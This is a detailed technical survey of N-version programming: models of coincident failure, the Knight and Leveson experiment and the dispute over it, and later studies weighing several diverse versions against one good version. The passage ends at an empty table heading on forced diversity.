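All these results are averages over the programs that a process might produce, and a particular pair can do much better or much worse. Once two versions exist, each either fails on a given input (1) or does not (0), and these values replace the difficulties. Littlewood and colleagues show that the joint failure rate is then the product of the two versions' failure rates plus the covariance of these values, which can be positive or negative. Bishop describes two reactor-protection programs whose faults could not make both wrong on the same input. They therefore do not contradict the model. Eckhardt and Lee compare such a case to a coin that lands heads twice in two tosses, which does not prove that the coin is biased.

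For the same reason, an engineer cannot use the model to work out how reliable a given system is. Estimating the difficulty of even one input would require running many separately written programs on it. The average also isn't always what matters to a buyer who will own only one system. Littlewood and colleagues imagine a process that produces versions failing on average once in 1,000 inputs, but where a buyer can be 99% confident only that a given version fails no more than once in 100. Adding a second version might only halve the average failure rate, yet lower that 99% limit tenfold. This would happen if the better versions all shared a few faults, while the extra faults in the worse versions affected different inputs.

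The reasoning is still useful for finished programs, because testers can sort inputs into classes and measure failure rates in each. Suppose that a tenth of inputs arrive during start-up, when each of two versions fails 1% of the time, and that each fails 0.01% of the time otherwise. Overall, each version fails on 0.109% of inputs, so the product rule gives about 1.2 joint failures per million inputs. Applying the rule within each class and then averaging gives ten per million. Littlewood and colleagues propose that regulators reject any claim that the pair fails less often than this class-based figure. The true rate is probably higher, since difficulty will usually vary within a class too.

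### What the teams share

The model also assumes that the two draws are independent, which Salako calls the independent sampling assumption. This is doubtful because programmers learn from the same books, teams hear about each other's work, and a project manager sends the same clarifications to everyone.

Salako's answer is that a shared influence violates the assumption only if its outcome is still uncertain. If two isolated teams have already been hired, their similar education is a settled fact. It makes their difficulty functions alike, and the resulting joint failures appear in the covariance between θA and θB. The draws themselves remain independent. If the outcome is still open and will affect both teams, it adds a further term on every input:

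P(both fail on x) = θA(x)θB(x) + Cov(the two teams' difficulties on x, over the possible outcomes).

Suppose the manager has yet to write a clarification. Half the time it will be clear and neither team will fail on a particular input, and half the time it will be misleading and each team will fail with probability 0.2. The input's average difficulty is therefore 0.1. If each team received a separately written clarification, both would fail with probability 0.1² = 0.01. If both receive the same one, that probability is 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.02. If this holds for all of the hard 1% of inputs, sharing the clarification doubles joint failures from 100 to 200 per million inputs.

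For teams working by the same process, this extra term is a variance, so it cannot be negative and can never help. With different processes it can be negative, and a manager may be able to make it so on purpose. In Salako's example, the teams choose their own algorithms but may not choose the same one. Their choices are then dependent, but in a way that should make them less likely to make the same mistakes. Contact between teams can also improve both programs, because people correct each other's errors. The programs then become both more reliable and more alike, and the effect on the system depends on which change is larger.

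### Testing the versions

Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, analysed this trade-off for testing. They assume that testers notice every failure and that programmers then remove the fault without introducing new ones. The remaining uncertainty is which test suite the testers happen to use. Let ξ(x, t) be the probability that a random version still fails on input x after testing with suite t, and let ζ(x) be its average over all the suites they might have used. If two versions from the same process go through separately chosen suites, both still fail on x with probability ζ(x)². If they go through the same suite, the probability is

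ζ(x)² + Var(ξ(x, T)),

where T is the randomly chosen suite. A weak suite leaves faults in both versions at once, so the two are no longer independent even on a fixed input.

The example with 1% of inputs at difficulty 0.1 shows the size of the effect. Suppose half of the possible suites expose every fault that matters on those inputs and the other half expose none. The table gives failures per million inputs for a pair of versions.

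| Testing | One version fails | Both fail | Both fail, if independent | Ratio to independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| One suite, used on both versions | 500 | 50 | 0.25 | 200 |
| A different suite for each version | 500 | 25 | 0.25 | 100 |
| Both suites, used on both versions | 250 | 25 | 0.06 | 400 |

Testing both versions with the same suite halves each version's failure rate and the rate of joint failure, so the pair is more reliable but further from independence. Using a different suite for each improves the individual versions just as much and leaves half as many joint failures as using the same suite.

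Even so, reduced diversity is not a reason to test less. When both versions go through both suites, they are further from independence than in any other row, but no other row has fewer joint failures. This holds beyond the example because, under Popov and Littlewood's assumptions, running both suites on both versions removes every fault that splitting the suites between them would have removed. They conclude that the choice depends on cost. If suites are expensive to write and cheap to run, it makes sense to run all of them on every version. If running them is the main expense, so that each version can go through only one, the versions should have different suites. With forced diversity, a shared suite could be better than different ones, because the variance becomes a covariance and may be negative, but Popov and Littlewood could not say when that would happen.

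They treat a clarification sent to all teams as a kind of shared test, because it corrects the same part of every version. A wrong clarification instead makes every version fail on the inputs it covers.

The outlook is worst for back-to-back testing, in which testers investigate only the inputs where the versions disagree. If versions that fail together always give the same wrong output, the testers find and remove only the faults that make one version fail alone, which the pair would have tolerated anyway. Each version becomes more reliable, but the pair does not. After exhaustive testing of this kind, the two versions fail on exactly the same inputs, so the pair is no more reliable than either version alone.

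## The Knight and Leveson experiment and the dispute over it

Eckhardt and Lee explained why separately written programs should fail together more often than the product rule predicts, but they had no measurements of how often real programs do. In 1984 John Knight, of the University of Virginia, and Nancy Leveson, of the University of California, Irvine, made such measurements by running 27 programs written to one specification on the same million inputs. Earlier researchers had found shared faults, but they had either assumed independence or designed their experiments for other purposes.

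### The experiment

The task, which came from an aerospace company, was to write a program that decides whether a set of radar reflections comes from a threat that justifies launching an interceptor missile. The program receives up to 100 points in a plane and checks 15 conditions, such as whether three consecutive points fit inside a circle of a given radius. It then combines the results according to a table of settings to decide whether to launch. Knight and Leveson also recorded the intermediate results, for a total of 241 yes-or-no outputs. They counted a program as failing on an input if any of the 241 was wrong or if the program stopped with an error.

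The programmers were students in senior and graduate classes, nine at Virginia and 18 at Irvine, and they all worked in Pascal. Knight and Leveson tried to remove the more obvious sources of dependence:

- Researchers at the Research Triangle Institute had already used the problem in a three-version study and found ambiguities in the specification. Knight and Leveson rewrote it to remove them.
- Students sent their questions by electronic mail. If a question exposed a general flaw in the specification, everyone received the answer. (This is the kind of shared influence that Salako later analysed.)
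- Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Every program got a different 200, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them.
- All the students used the same supplied function to compare real numbers, to six significant digits, so that harmless rounding differences would not look like failures.

Knight and Leveson checked the programs' outputs against those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. This reference program could have had faults too. But if it alone had been wrong on some input, all 27 students' programs would have appeared to fail on that input, and no more than eight ever appeared to fail on the same one.

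The tests ran intermittently on fifteen computers from May to September. Each input represented an unusual event on the radar. If such an event occurs every ten minutes, a million of them would take about twenty years of operation.

### 1,255 coincident failures

The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. The worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1%. Most programs did better than their programmers had guessed.

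The programs also failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The table compares the number of inputs on which several programs failed with the number expected under independence, calculated from the programs' individual failure counts.

| Programs failing on the same input | Inputs observed | Inputs expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 551 | 126 |
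| 3 | 343 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 242 | 0.001 |
| 5 to 8 | 119 | practically 0 |
| **2 or more** | **1,255** | **127** |

Knight and Leveson tested the bottom row. Let p₁ to p₂₇ be the programs' failure rates. If failures are independent, the probability that no program fails on a given input is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇).

For exactly one program to fail, that program must fail while all the others work. Adding up the 27 ways this can happen gives

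P₁ = P₀p₁/(1 − p₁) + P₀p₂/(1 − p₂) + … + P₀p₂₇/(1 − p₂₇).

The probability that two or more versions fail on the same input is P = 1 − P₀ − P₁. The published failure counts give a value of about 0.000127, or 127 inputs in a million.

Even if the programs were independent, chance would move the count some way above or below 127. In n tests, the number K of coincident failures has a binomial distribution with standard deviation √(nP(1 − P)), which is about 11 here. The test statistic is the gap between the observed and expected counts, measured in standard deviations:

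z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P)).

Under independence, z would exceed 2.33 only 1% of the time. Knight and Leveson reported a z of 100.51 and rejected independence. (The failure counts they printed give about 100.2, a difference of no importance.)

So chance cannot explain the result. But z is a poor measure of how strong the dependence was, because it grows with the number of tests, and the ratios of observed to expected failures are more informative. Coincident failures were ten times as common as expected under independence, and inputs on which three or more programs failed were about 1,500 times as common. On average, a pair of programs failed together on 13 inputs in a million, compared with an expected 0.36.

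Attending the same lectures probably does not explain all of the students' shared mistakes, because many of the joint failures involved programs from both universities, as these four pairs show.

| Virginia program (failures) | Irvine program (failures) | Failed together | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No. 8 (323) | No. 20 (936) | 323 | 0.3 |
| No. 7 (71) | No. 14 (1,368) | 71 | 0.1 |
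| No. 3 (2,297) | No. 20 (936) | 325 | 2.1 |
| No. 3 (2,297) | No. 22 (9,656) | 52 | 22 |

Every time program 8 failed, program 20 failed too, even though it was written on the other side of the country, so program 20 would have been useless as a backup for program 8. The two least reliable programs, 3 and 22, failed together only a little more than twice as often as expected if failures were independent, so a few bad programs alone did not cause the excess of joint failures.

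### The faults behind the failures

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the 27 programs, and about half of them involved two or more programs. In one case, four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the cosine hardly changes near 180 degrees, and the comparison function kept only six digits. For example, an angle 0.0005 radians short of 180 degrees is 3.14109 to six digits, while 180 degrees is 3.14159, so a program that compares angles treats them as different. Their cosines, −0.999999875 and −1, both round to −1.00000, so a program that compares cosines treats them as equal.

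The cosine fault seldom made two programs fail together, but another shared fault often did. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by calculating the angle at one of them. The angle is 0 degrees if that point is at an end and 180 degrees if it is between the other two. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. The omission caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, because it interacted differently with the rest of each program. The first program also failed on all 37 inputs that made the second fail. If the failures had been independent, the expected number of joint failures would have been 0.009.

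Knight and Leveson attributed the cosine fault to a poor understanding of numerical analysis and the other fault to a poor understanding of geometry, and did not blame the specification for either. They had two hypotheses about why so many faults were shared. One was that some parts of the problem were harder for everyone, which is the idea behind the difficulty function. The other was that programmers make many unique mistakes too, but compilers and tests catch those more easily, leaving mostly shared ones. If the second is right, more testing would leave fewer faults, but a larger proportion of them would be shared.

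In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) traced the failures back to the code. In some cases the programmers had made equivalent logical errors. In others, apparently different errors in different programs caused correlated failures. The researchers attribute this to inputs that are special cases and cause difficulty in several parts of the solution.

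Three points in a straight line are a likely example of such a special case. Suppose one program fits a circle through three points using a formula that divides by the area of their triangle. When the points lie on a straight line, the area is zero and the program stops with an error. A second program fits the circle correctly but doesn't handle the 180-degree case when it calculates an angle. The two programmers made unrelated mistakes in different parts of their code, but both programs fail on the same input.

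Paul Ammann and Knight (1987), in *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis*, mapped the inputs that triggered some of the faults in these programs. They varied two of an input's coordinates and held the rest fixed. In the cross-sections they show, the failing inputs formed patches with no correct results inside them. The patches differed so much in size that Ammann and Knight scanned one in steps of 0.2 and another in steps of a millionth. Two programs fail together wherever their patches overlap, even if different mistakes produced the patches. For the 180-degree fault, one program's patch lay entirely inside the other's, as far as a million random inputs could show.

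### What Knight and Leveson concluded

In their formal conclusion, Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independent errors at the 99% confidence level, but only for the particular problem they had used. They said they did not know whether the result would extend to other programs, and they called for more experiments.

Knight and Leveson concluded that an N-version system might be less reliable than a calculation assuming independence would predict. They did not conclude that N-version programming is ineffective or that nobody should use it. An engineer might still reach the required reliability by using more versions, provided that the calculation used Eckhardt and Lee's model.

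Knight and Leveson also gave advice, and its wording changed between versions of their 1986 paper. In the preprint, they suggested delaying the use of N-version programming in crucial systems until more evidence was available. The journal version, as they quote it in their later reply to critics, limits this suggestion to systems whose reliability analysis had assumed independence. In the reply, they call the rejection of independence their only conclusion. That is true of the statistics, but a reader in the aircraft industry could reasonably have noticed the advice too.

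### Process and programmers

Avižienis had called this kind of independence the fundamental conjecture of N-version programming. He and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, did not accept that the experiment had tested it. Knight and Leveson answered them publicly nearly five years after first presenting their results, quoting their objections one at a time.

The broadest objection was that the students had not really done N-version programming. *Software Fault Tolerance*, Avižienis's 1990 review article in *Informatica*, describes N-version programming as a rigorous process. A coordinating team handles all questions in writing and keeps records, so that investigators can later trace how a fault spread from one programming team to another. The specification states what the program must do and lets the teams decide how, though it may require them to use different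 algorithms, languages or tools. Avižienis found no record of such rules in Knight and Leveson's paper, and wrote that their numbers measured only "their casual programming process and their classroom programmers".

Knight and Leveson replied that they had followed the published definition, which required only that the versions be written independently. They had banned discussion among the programmers, some of whom lived 3,000 miles apart, and had answered questions in writing. Chen and Kelly had used the same procedure at UCLA.

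It is hard to fault Knight and Leveson for breaking the strict guidelines, because nobody had drawn them up yet. Avižienis writes in *Dependable Computing Depends on Structured Fault Tolerance* (1995) that the guidelines grew out of UCLA's first four studies and that his group first applied them in its six-language project. That project came about three years after the Virginia and Irvine students wrote their programs.

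The stricter process might still produce versions that fail independently, regardless of when it was devised. The best evidence against this comes from a NASA study, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, led by David Eckhardt, with Kelly among the researchers. Teams at four universities wrote 20 programs by a method that Knight and Leveson describe as closely related to the one in the six-language project. The researchers ran these programs on 921,000 inputs and also rejected the hypothesis that the versions fail independently. The study does not settle how much a stricter process helps. That would require developing the same application under both processes and comparing the joint failures, and Knight and Leveson knew of no such data. In 1995, Avižienis still called it a conjecture that more diverse versions are less likely to produce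 the same wrong results.

Avižienis and Lyu objected that Knight and Leveson's students each worked alone on a class project, whereas UCLA's worked in pairs, full-time and paid, for twelve weeks in the summer. Knight and Leveson could not see how these differences would stop people making similar errors, and noted that the UCLA programmers were students too. Of their own 27 programmers, 21 had less than a year of experience outside their degrees. But one Irvine participant with more than ten years of professional experience wrote a program whose failures correlated with those of a program by a Virginia student who had none.

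One such case proves little about professionals in general. Knight and Leveson thought it reasonable to suppose that students' mistakes are more random than professionals'. If so, professionals might produce more coincident failures, but nobody had the data to test this.

Avižienis also objected to the word "experiment", because it implies that others can repeat the procedure. Knight and Leveson had published the procedure and the specification. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) describes how researchers have since repeated the study with programs generated by language models.

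### Whether more testing would have helped

Joseph called 200 acceptance tests "completely unacceptable" for life-critical software. Kelly concluded more generally from the experiment that versions without systematic testing contain related faults.

Poor program quality is not a convincing explanation of Knight and Leveson's result. They agreed that their procedure would be inadequate for life-critical software, but the 200 tests were meant only to keep unsuitable programs out of the experiment, and the students had already tested their own work. The programs failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs. In Kelly's earlier UCLA experiment, 18 programs failed on an average of 27%, though Knight and Leveson acknowledged that Kelly might have chosen difficult inputs.

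The evidence conflicts on whether testing removes shared faults in particular. Timothy Shimeall and Leveson studied eight versions of a program and found that extensive testing was unlikely to catch the faults behind correlated failures. This may be because test designers overlook the same cases as programmers. But *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* describes a study of 20 programs in which system testing exposed 61 faults. Seven were similar faults in more than one program, and at least one had spread to as many as 14 components. Most of the seven were trivial, and proper testing would have caught them easily. Only two were difficult, and both came from ambiguities in the specification.

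So the critics were probably right that good testing can remove careless shared mistakes, but the remaining failures would not necessarily be independent. Popov and Littlewood's later analysis shows that testing can make a pair of versions both more reliable and less independent.

### What counts as a failure

Joseph thought that Knight and Leveson had defined system failure too strictly, because they counted a voted system as failing whenever a majority of its versions failed on the same input. In Joseph's view, the system gives a wrong result only if those versions make similar errors, since wrong answers that differ cannot form a majority.

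Knight and Leveson answered that, under every definition of failure they had seen, a system has also failed if it produces no output when it should. By Joseph's standard, a programmer could make any program perfectly reliable by having it abort every time.

Which definition is right depends on what happens when the voter produces no answer. A railway signal can turn red and stop the trains, so detecting a disagreement is very useful there. An aircraft in flight may have no equivalent of stopping. The distinction made little difference in this experiment because all 241 outputs were yes or no, so two programs that were both wrong about the same output must have agreed.

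Programs could fail together by getting different outputs wrong. A voter that treats all 241 outputs as a single answer would then find no majority, while a voter that takes each output separately might get every one right. Kelly and colleagues had criticised the single-answer method as extreme, so A. J. Margosis, a master's student at Virginia, repeated the voting one output at a time. The results were the same, which suggests that programs that failed together were usually wrong about the same outputs. Avižienis and Lyu misread the experiment when they also complained that it had reduced the 241 outputs to one yes-or-no variable, since the comparison used all of them.

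### The six-language study

The critics' main evidence was a UCLA study by Avižienis, Lyu and Werner Schütz. Six teams each wrote a program to land an airliner automatically, and each used a different language: Pascal, C, Ada, Modula-2, Prolog or T. The researchers removed 82 faults before accepting the programs, including only one identical pair. Later testing uncovered five more, including another identical pair, and an inspection of the code found six others, all different. Avižienis and Lyu wrote that these results differed from Knight and Leveson's.

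Knight and Leveson replied that the two studies had measured different things. The UCLA researchers counted identical faults and published no failure rates, so nobody could tell from their papers whether the programs failed independently.

The UCLA team also ran its finished programs on only about 1,000 inputs. Six programs picked at random from Knight and Leveson's 27 would on average have had coincident failures on fewer than 200 inputs in a million. A thousand tests would most likely have shown none, even though the average pair failed together 36 times as often as independence predicts, so finding none would not have been evidence of independence.

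The two sides also disagreed about which study gave diversity a better chance. Avižienis and Lyu considered the launch problem too small, since its specification ran to six pages and one student had solved it in 327 lines. Their own study at UCLA had a 64-page specification and programs of at least 1,250 lines. Knight and Leveson thought both problems were small by industrial standards, where a medium-sized program has at least 50,000 lines. They said their specification was short because they had deliberately left out all advice on how to solve the problem. The UCLA specification prescribed algorithms and data structures, along with intermediate values for the voter to compare. The UCLA team admitted that it had overspecified part of the logic.

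If all the teams follow the same prescribed design, comparing their programs will not reveal a mistake in that design. This is a reasonable explanation of why UCLA found so few identical faults, but Knight and Leveson overstated it when they called the six designs practically identical. In the same reply, they wrote that diversity has no precise definition and that nobody can therefore determine whether a set of programs has it.

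They made a stronger argument when they pointed out that the proportion of identical faults had risen after testing, from two of the 82 to two of the five. We would expect this if testing mostly removes unique mistakes, but five faults are too few to be sure.

Both sides knew that the argument was as much about aircraft as about student programs. In his 1990 article, Avižienis warned against a "premature preoccupation with numerical results", since his own process had still been developing, but he considered the process ready for practical use and noted that airliners were already flying with software in two or more versions. Knight and Leveson were surprised that anyone could think it too early to produce numerical results but not too early to use the method in airliners. For the most critical aircraft systems, regulators in practice accept no more than one failure in a billion hours of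 operation, and nobody had shown that N-version programming could guarantee that rate. Of the university experiments Knight and Leveson reviewed, only Shimeall and Leveson's had tried to find out whether the money for extra versions would be better spent on something else, such as more thorough testing of a single program.

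## Whether several dependent versions beat one good version

Combining several versions of a program can be worthwhile even when they do not fail independently. Engineers, particularly in the United States, have often cited Knight and Leveson's experiment as a reason not to write several versions. Using data from that experiment, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) calculated in *N-version design Versus one Good Version* that an average version failed on 698 inputs in a million, while an average group of three with majority voting failed on 37. Voting therefore prevented 95% of the failures. If the versions had failed independently, the group would have failed on about one input in a million, so assuming independence would have underestimated its failure rate more than thirtyfold.

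One bad program accounts for much of the gain from voting. Leaving out the worst of the 27 programs halves the average failure rate of a single version, to 354 in a million, but lowers the rate for a voted group of three only from 37 to 32 in a million, because voting already protected most groups against that program. In their 2001 review, Littlewood and colleagues describe diversity as insurance against getting an unusually unreliable version. Six of the programs never failed, so a buyer who happened to pick one of them would have gained nothing from voting. Some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single versions.

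### Hatton's case for several versions

An engineer with a fixed budget has to choose between several ordinary versions and one version that gets all the money. Hatton (1997), in *N-version design versus one good version*, recommended several versions, especially where failures are expensive. As Littlewood, Popov and Strigini present it, the argument has four steps:

1. Separately written versions fail together more often than independence predicts, but combining them still lowers the failure rate by a large factor.
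2. Spending the same effort on one state-of-the-art version lowers its failure rate by a smaller factor.
3. So several ordinary versions are more reliable than one very good one.
4. The factor in step 1 grows as the versions improve, though more slowly than it would under independence. The case for several versions is therefore strongest when the reliability target is high.

The 1986 data support step 1. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini checked step 4 by removing the worst of Knight and Leveson's programs one at a time, to imitate a better development process, and recalculating the gain.

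| Programs left | One version, failures per million | Three versions voting, failures per million | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 698 | 36.7 | 19 times |
| 23 | 191 | 25.8 | 7 times |
| 19 | 83 | 4.7 | 18 times |
| 15 | 31 | 1.3 | 25 times |
| 12 | 17 | 0.18 | 92 times |

They took this as support for Hatton, but it is weak support. The gain fell to 7 before it rose, and the 92 depends on only four inputs in the whole million. (Any two of the last 12 programs belong to ten of the 220 possible groups of three, so four joint failures produce 40 group failures, or 0.18 per group.)

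Data from NASA's four-university study show the opposite trend. In *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, sixty programmers wrote 20 programs for an aircraft navigation unit with eight accelerometers. Each program must work out which accelerometers have failed and calculate the aircraft's acceleration from the rest. The difficulty depends on how many had failed before the run and whether another fails during it.

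| Sensors already failed | Another fails during the run | One version, failures per million | Three versions voting, failures per million | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | 73 | 17 | 4 times |
| 0 | yes | 472 | 140 | 3 times |
| 1 | no | 38 | 18 | 2 times |
| 1 | yes | 6,387 | 100 | 64 times |
| 2 | no | 83 | 17 | 5 times |
| 2 | yes | 28,928 | 2,400 | 12 times |

The gain is smallest where the versions are most reliable. The rows don't quite test Hatton's claim, because they all use the same 20 programs on different inputs, while Hatton was writing about better programs. Littlewood and colleagues accepted that neither experiment was designed for the question. Their preliminary modelling showed that dependence could rise or fall as versions improved, and they saw no way to predict which would happen on a given project. They therefore rejected Hatton's general conclusion, though several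 versions may still be better in a particular case.

Even within the NASA study, the results varied widely. Bishop reports that the average group of three still failed a quarter as often as a single version. Depending on the operating mode, 60% to 80% of the groups masked every failure, but in a tenth of all groups voting removed at most a fifth of the failures.

### The same money spent on one version

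The critics disagree most directly on step 2 of Hatton's argument, which is about cost. In *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time*, Pike (2009) accepts that extra versions improve reliability but considers the improvement too small to justify the expense. Pike cites a 2001 article by the computer scientist Lui Sha, who concluded that one implementation given all the time and money is almost always better than three that share them.

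Who is right depends on how quickly reliability improves with spending. Suppose a program's failure rate is inversely proportional to what it cost. Three versions that share a budget will then each fail three times as often as a single version that gets all of it, and voting has to lower the failure rate more than threefold to be worthwhile. If the failure rate falls with the square of the money spent, voting has to lower it more than ninefold, and if it falls with the cube, more than 27-fold. The average gain of 19 in Knight and Leveson's data would be enough in the first two cases, while NASA's average gain of four would be enough only in the first. (Cheaper versions might also have a different gain from the ones in these experiments.)

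Returns on testing diminish quickly. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reproduce data on a program that failed on 0.26% of inputs after programmers removed three bugs. Removing three more lowered this only to 0.08%. Later bugs also take longer to find, since a bug that affects one input in 10,000 needs 10,000 random tests on average. At this rate, making a program ten times as reliable takes roughly ten times as much testing, which is close to the case where voting has to improve reliability only threefold.

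Code reading, static analysis and run-time checks are also alternatives to building several versions. Shimeall and Leveson (1991) compared these methods and testing with voting in *An empirical comparison of software fault tolerance and fault elimination*. How fast reliability improves with spending is much less clear for these methods than for testing. Popov and Strigini write in *The Reliability of Diverse Systems* that designers do not know precisely how cost-effective diversity will be compared with other ways of making a system dependable.

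Three versions can cost more or less than three times as much as one. The 2001 review by Littlewood and colleagues lists factors that push the cost each way. Each version needs its own programmers, but all of them can share one specification if it is clear enough that the teams do not interpret it differently. Someone also has to design the voter and coordinate the teams. Comparing the versions' outputs is a cheap way to test them. According to Bishop, researchers found 31 of 33 faults this way in three reactor-protection programs from the Project on Diverse Software (PODS).

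The review also describes a system built by industrial programmers working to commercial standards. The system runs one version, checks its result, and switches to a second version if the check fails. This prevented about 70% of the failures that the first version would have had alone, reducing failures by a factor of about three. The system cost at most roughly twice as much as the first version alone, since the second version did not need all the functions of the first.

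Neither a better program nor more versions will correct a wrong specification. Specification faults also tend to outlast other faults. In a German experiment with three reactor programs, only 12 of the 104 faults came from the specification, but they made up 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing. Bishop warns that relying too heavily on software diversity may only produce "high conformity to the wrong specification".

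Voting gives some protection if the specification is ambiguous or incomplete, because teams may fill the gaps differently. All the faults in the PODS programs came from such gaps. Five occurred in only one of the three versions, so the other two versions could have outvoted it. Two other faults occurred in two versions. Separate teams also ask more questions about a specification than one team would, which exposes contradictions and omissions.

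### Why some programs failed together less often

In 2002, 34 teams of undergraduates at the Chinese University of Hong Kong wrote programs for the navigation unit from the NASA study. Cai, Lyu and Vouk (2005), in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, ran the programs on 100,000 random inputs. Thirty never failed, and the other four failed on 2, 618, 1,351 and 2,760 inputs. Two programs failed together on 57 inputs, and no input made three fail. In the NASA study, coincident failures were about forty times as frequent, and eight programs failed together on some inputs.

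Cai and colleagues' simplest estimate is that voting among three versions improved reliability by a factor of about 15,000. They obtained this by dividing the 57 joint failures by the 5,984 possible groups of three. But each pair of programs belongs to 32 of those groups, and when both fail together, the vote fails in all 32. Correcting for this gives a gain of about 450, still the largest in any of these experiments. Their other estimate, a range of 900 to 20,000, relies on the same miscount. They also report a gain of 80 to 330 for the NASA programs, which is hard to reconcile with the table of sensor states, where no gain exceeds 64.

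The Hong Kong programs' failures were close to independent overall. Their individual failure counts predict 63 joint failures, compared with the 57 observed. But this agreement comes from two opposite effects:

- Programs 22 and 34 failed together on 25 inputs, three times as many as the eight expected under independence. Both failed mostly when a sensor broke during the run. Applying the product rule separately to each sensor state predicts about 24 joint failures, so nearly all of the excess comes from some states being harder than others, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model.
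- Programs 22 and 29 never failed together, although independence predicts 17 joint failures. They failed almost entirely in different sensor states.

The Hong Kong programs did much better than NASA's on the same task, so an easier problem does not explain the difference. Weaker tests do not explain it either, because both sets of programs had passed about 1,200 tests from the same generator. The Hong Kong programs then ran on only a ninth as many inputs, but this affects the number of coincident failures, not their rate.

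The specification is a better explanation. NASA's teams worked from an early draft with errors and ambiguities, and asked an average of 150 questions each, while the Hong Kong teams received a corrected version. Cai and colleagues also credit better training, because their students no longer made mistakes such as dividing by zero or forgetting to initialize a variable. One uninitialized variable in a single NASA program caused more than half of that study's nearly 100,000 failures. Cai and colleagues found that without that fault, the estimated joint failure rates of the two studies would have been comparable. So one bad program may account for a large part of the difference, as one did in the 1986 data. The difference is hard to see from the number of faults, since testers found seven in the NASA programs and six in the Hong Kong ones.

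A flight-control experiment by the University of Iowa and Rockwell gives more evidence that process matters. Its teams asked only 11 questions each, and their programs went through two rounds of acceptance tests. Bishop reports that after the first round, the average group of three versions was about 13 times as reliable as one version. After the second round, 11 of the 12 programs had no known faults, so any group of three would have masked every failure. Because the process and the tests improved together, the experiment does not show how much each contributed.

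The choice of problem can also matter. Bishop suggests that Knight and Leveson's launch problem was close to a worst case because of error masking. Suppose a program's output is true whenever at least one of several conditions is true. If the program gets one condition wrong, the output is still correct as long as another condition is true. The mistake shows only when all the other conditions are false, which happens on the same inputs for every version.

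Suppose an internal error can cause a visible failure on only a share P₀ of inputs, and two versions make internal errors independently, with probabilities a and b. They fail visibly with probabilities P₀a and P₀b, and fail together with probability P₀ab. The product rule, applied to their visible failure rates, predicts P₀²ab, so joint failures are 1/P₀ times as common as predicted. If P₀ is one in fifty, they are fifty times as common, even though the programmers made unrelated mistakes. The launch problem contains many conditions that can hide errors in this way, and Bishop estimates that they could raise joint failures by one or two orders of magnitude. The navigation problem has few, so its joint failures need other explanations.

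To find out what is typical, researchers need many problems. In *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, van der Meulen (2008) used more than 2.5 million programs that people around the world had submitted to a programming contest website for about 1,500 problems. For most of the problems studied, van der Meulen ran the programs on 2,500 or 10,000 inputs and calculated how often both programs in a pair failed. Among unreliable programs, failures were close to independent. Among reliable ones, a pair failed about 100 times less often than a single program, on average.

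For comparison, an average pair of Knight and Leveson's programs failed together about 50 times less often than a single program did. If two programs fail independently, the gain is 10 when each fails on a tenth of inputs and 10,000 when each fails on one input in 10,000. A gain of about 100 among reliable programs therefore suggests that step 4 of Hatton's argument is partly right. The gain increases as poor programs improve, but it falls further behind what independence predicts. A majority vote among three of these reliable programs would give a somewhat smaller gain than a pair, between 33 and 100, because the vote fails whenever any two of them fail together.

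The contest programs were small, and university students probably wrote most of them. Entrants learned from the website only whether a program was right and, if not, roughly what kind of error it had made, and they could keep resubmitting. Nobody controlled how they worked. The collection is therefore stronger evidence that diversity helps across many kinds of problem than it is of how much diversity would help in an aircraft.

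### Reliability too high to test

If the reliability target is modest, engineers can test the whole voted system without assuming anything about whether the versions fail independently. According to the 2001 review, 4,600 representative tests without a failure give 99% confidence that a system fails no more than once in 1,000 uses.

Regulators expect far more of the most critical aircraft systems. Butler and Finelli consider a system that may fail on only one in a billion ten-hour flights. Its mean time to failure is ten billion hours, so testers running a single copy would wait an average of 1.1 million years for one failure. With 10,000 copies in parallel, they would still wait an average of 114 years.

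Assuming independence was attractive because it let people calculate the probability of a joint failure by multiplying the versions' individual failure probabilities. Suppose testers show that each of three versions fails once in a million runs, which is feasible. If the versions fail independently, a majority of them fails about three times in a trillion runs. At one run per second, that is about one chance in 100 million of a failure in any hour. Testers can calculate this without waiting to observe a joint failure. If the versions may be dependent, the same test results are compatible with any hourly failure probability from zero to about one in 200.

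Testing cannot establish independence at this level either, as another of Butler and Finelli's examples shows. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and joint failures occur once in ten million hours. A hundred years of testing would probably produce no joint failure. If the testers concluded that the versions were independent, they would calculate a failure rate more than 300 times too low. Measuring the joint failures of each pair directly would not save time. A voted system fails at least as often as any two of its versions fail together, so testers would have to show that every pair meets the system's target, which takes as long as testing the system itself. Knight and Leveson could reject independence only because their programs failed together often enough to observe.

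This also limits what anyone can learn about costs. Experiments can compare several versions with one better version at low or moderate reliability, but not at the reliability that the most critical systems require. Butler and Finelli conclude that for such systems, the choice between software fault tolerance and formal verification (a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification) must rest on extrapolation or on reasoning without experiments.

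## Forced diversity in aircraft, railways and reactors

Engineers who build flight controls, railway signals and reactor protection systems have to decide whether several versions are worth the money before experiments settle the question. Many have chosen forced diversity, in which the designer requires specific differences between replicas instead of hoping that separate teams will produce them. Each required difference removes some shared causes of failure but leaves others.

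### What a designer can vary

| What differs | Shared cause it removes | Shared cause it leaves |
|---|---|---|
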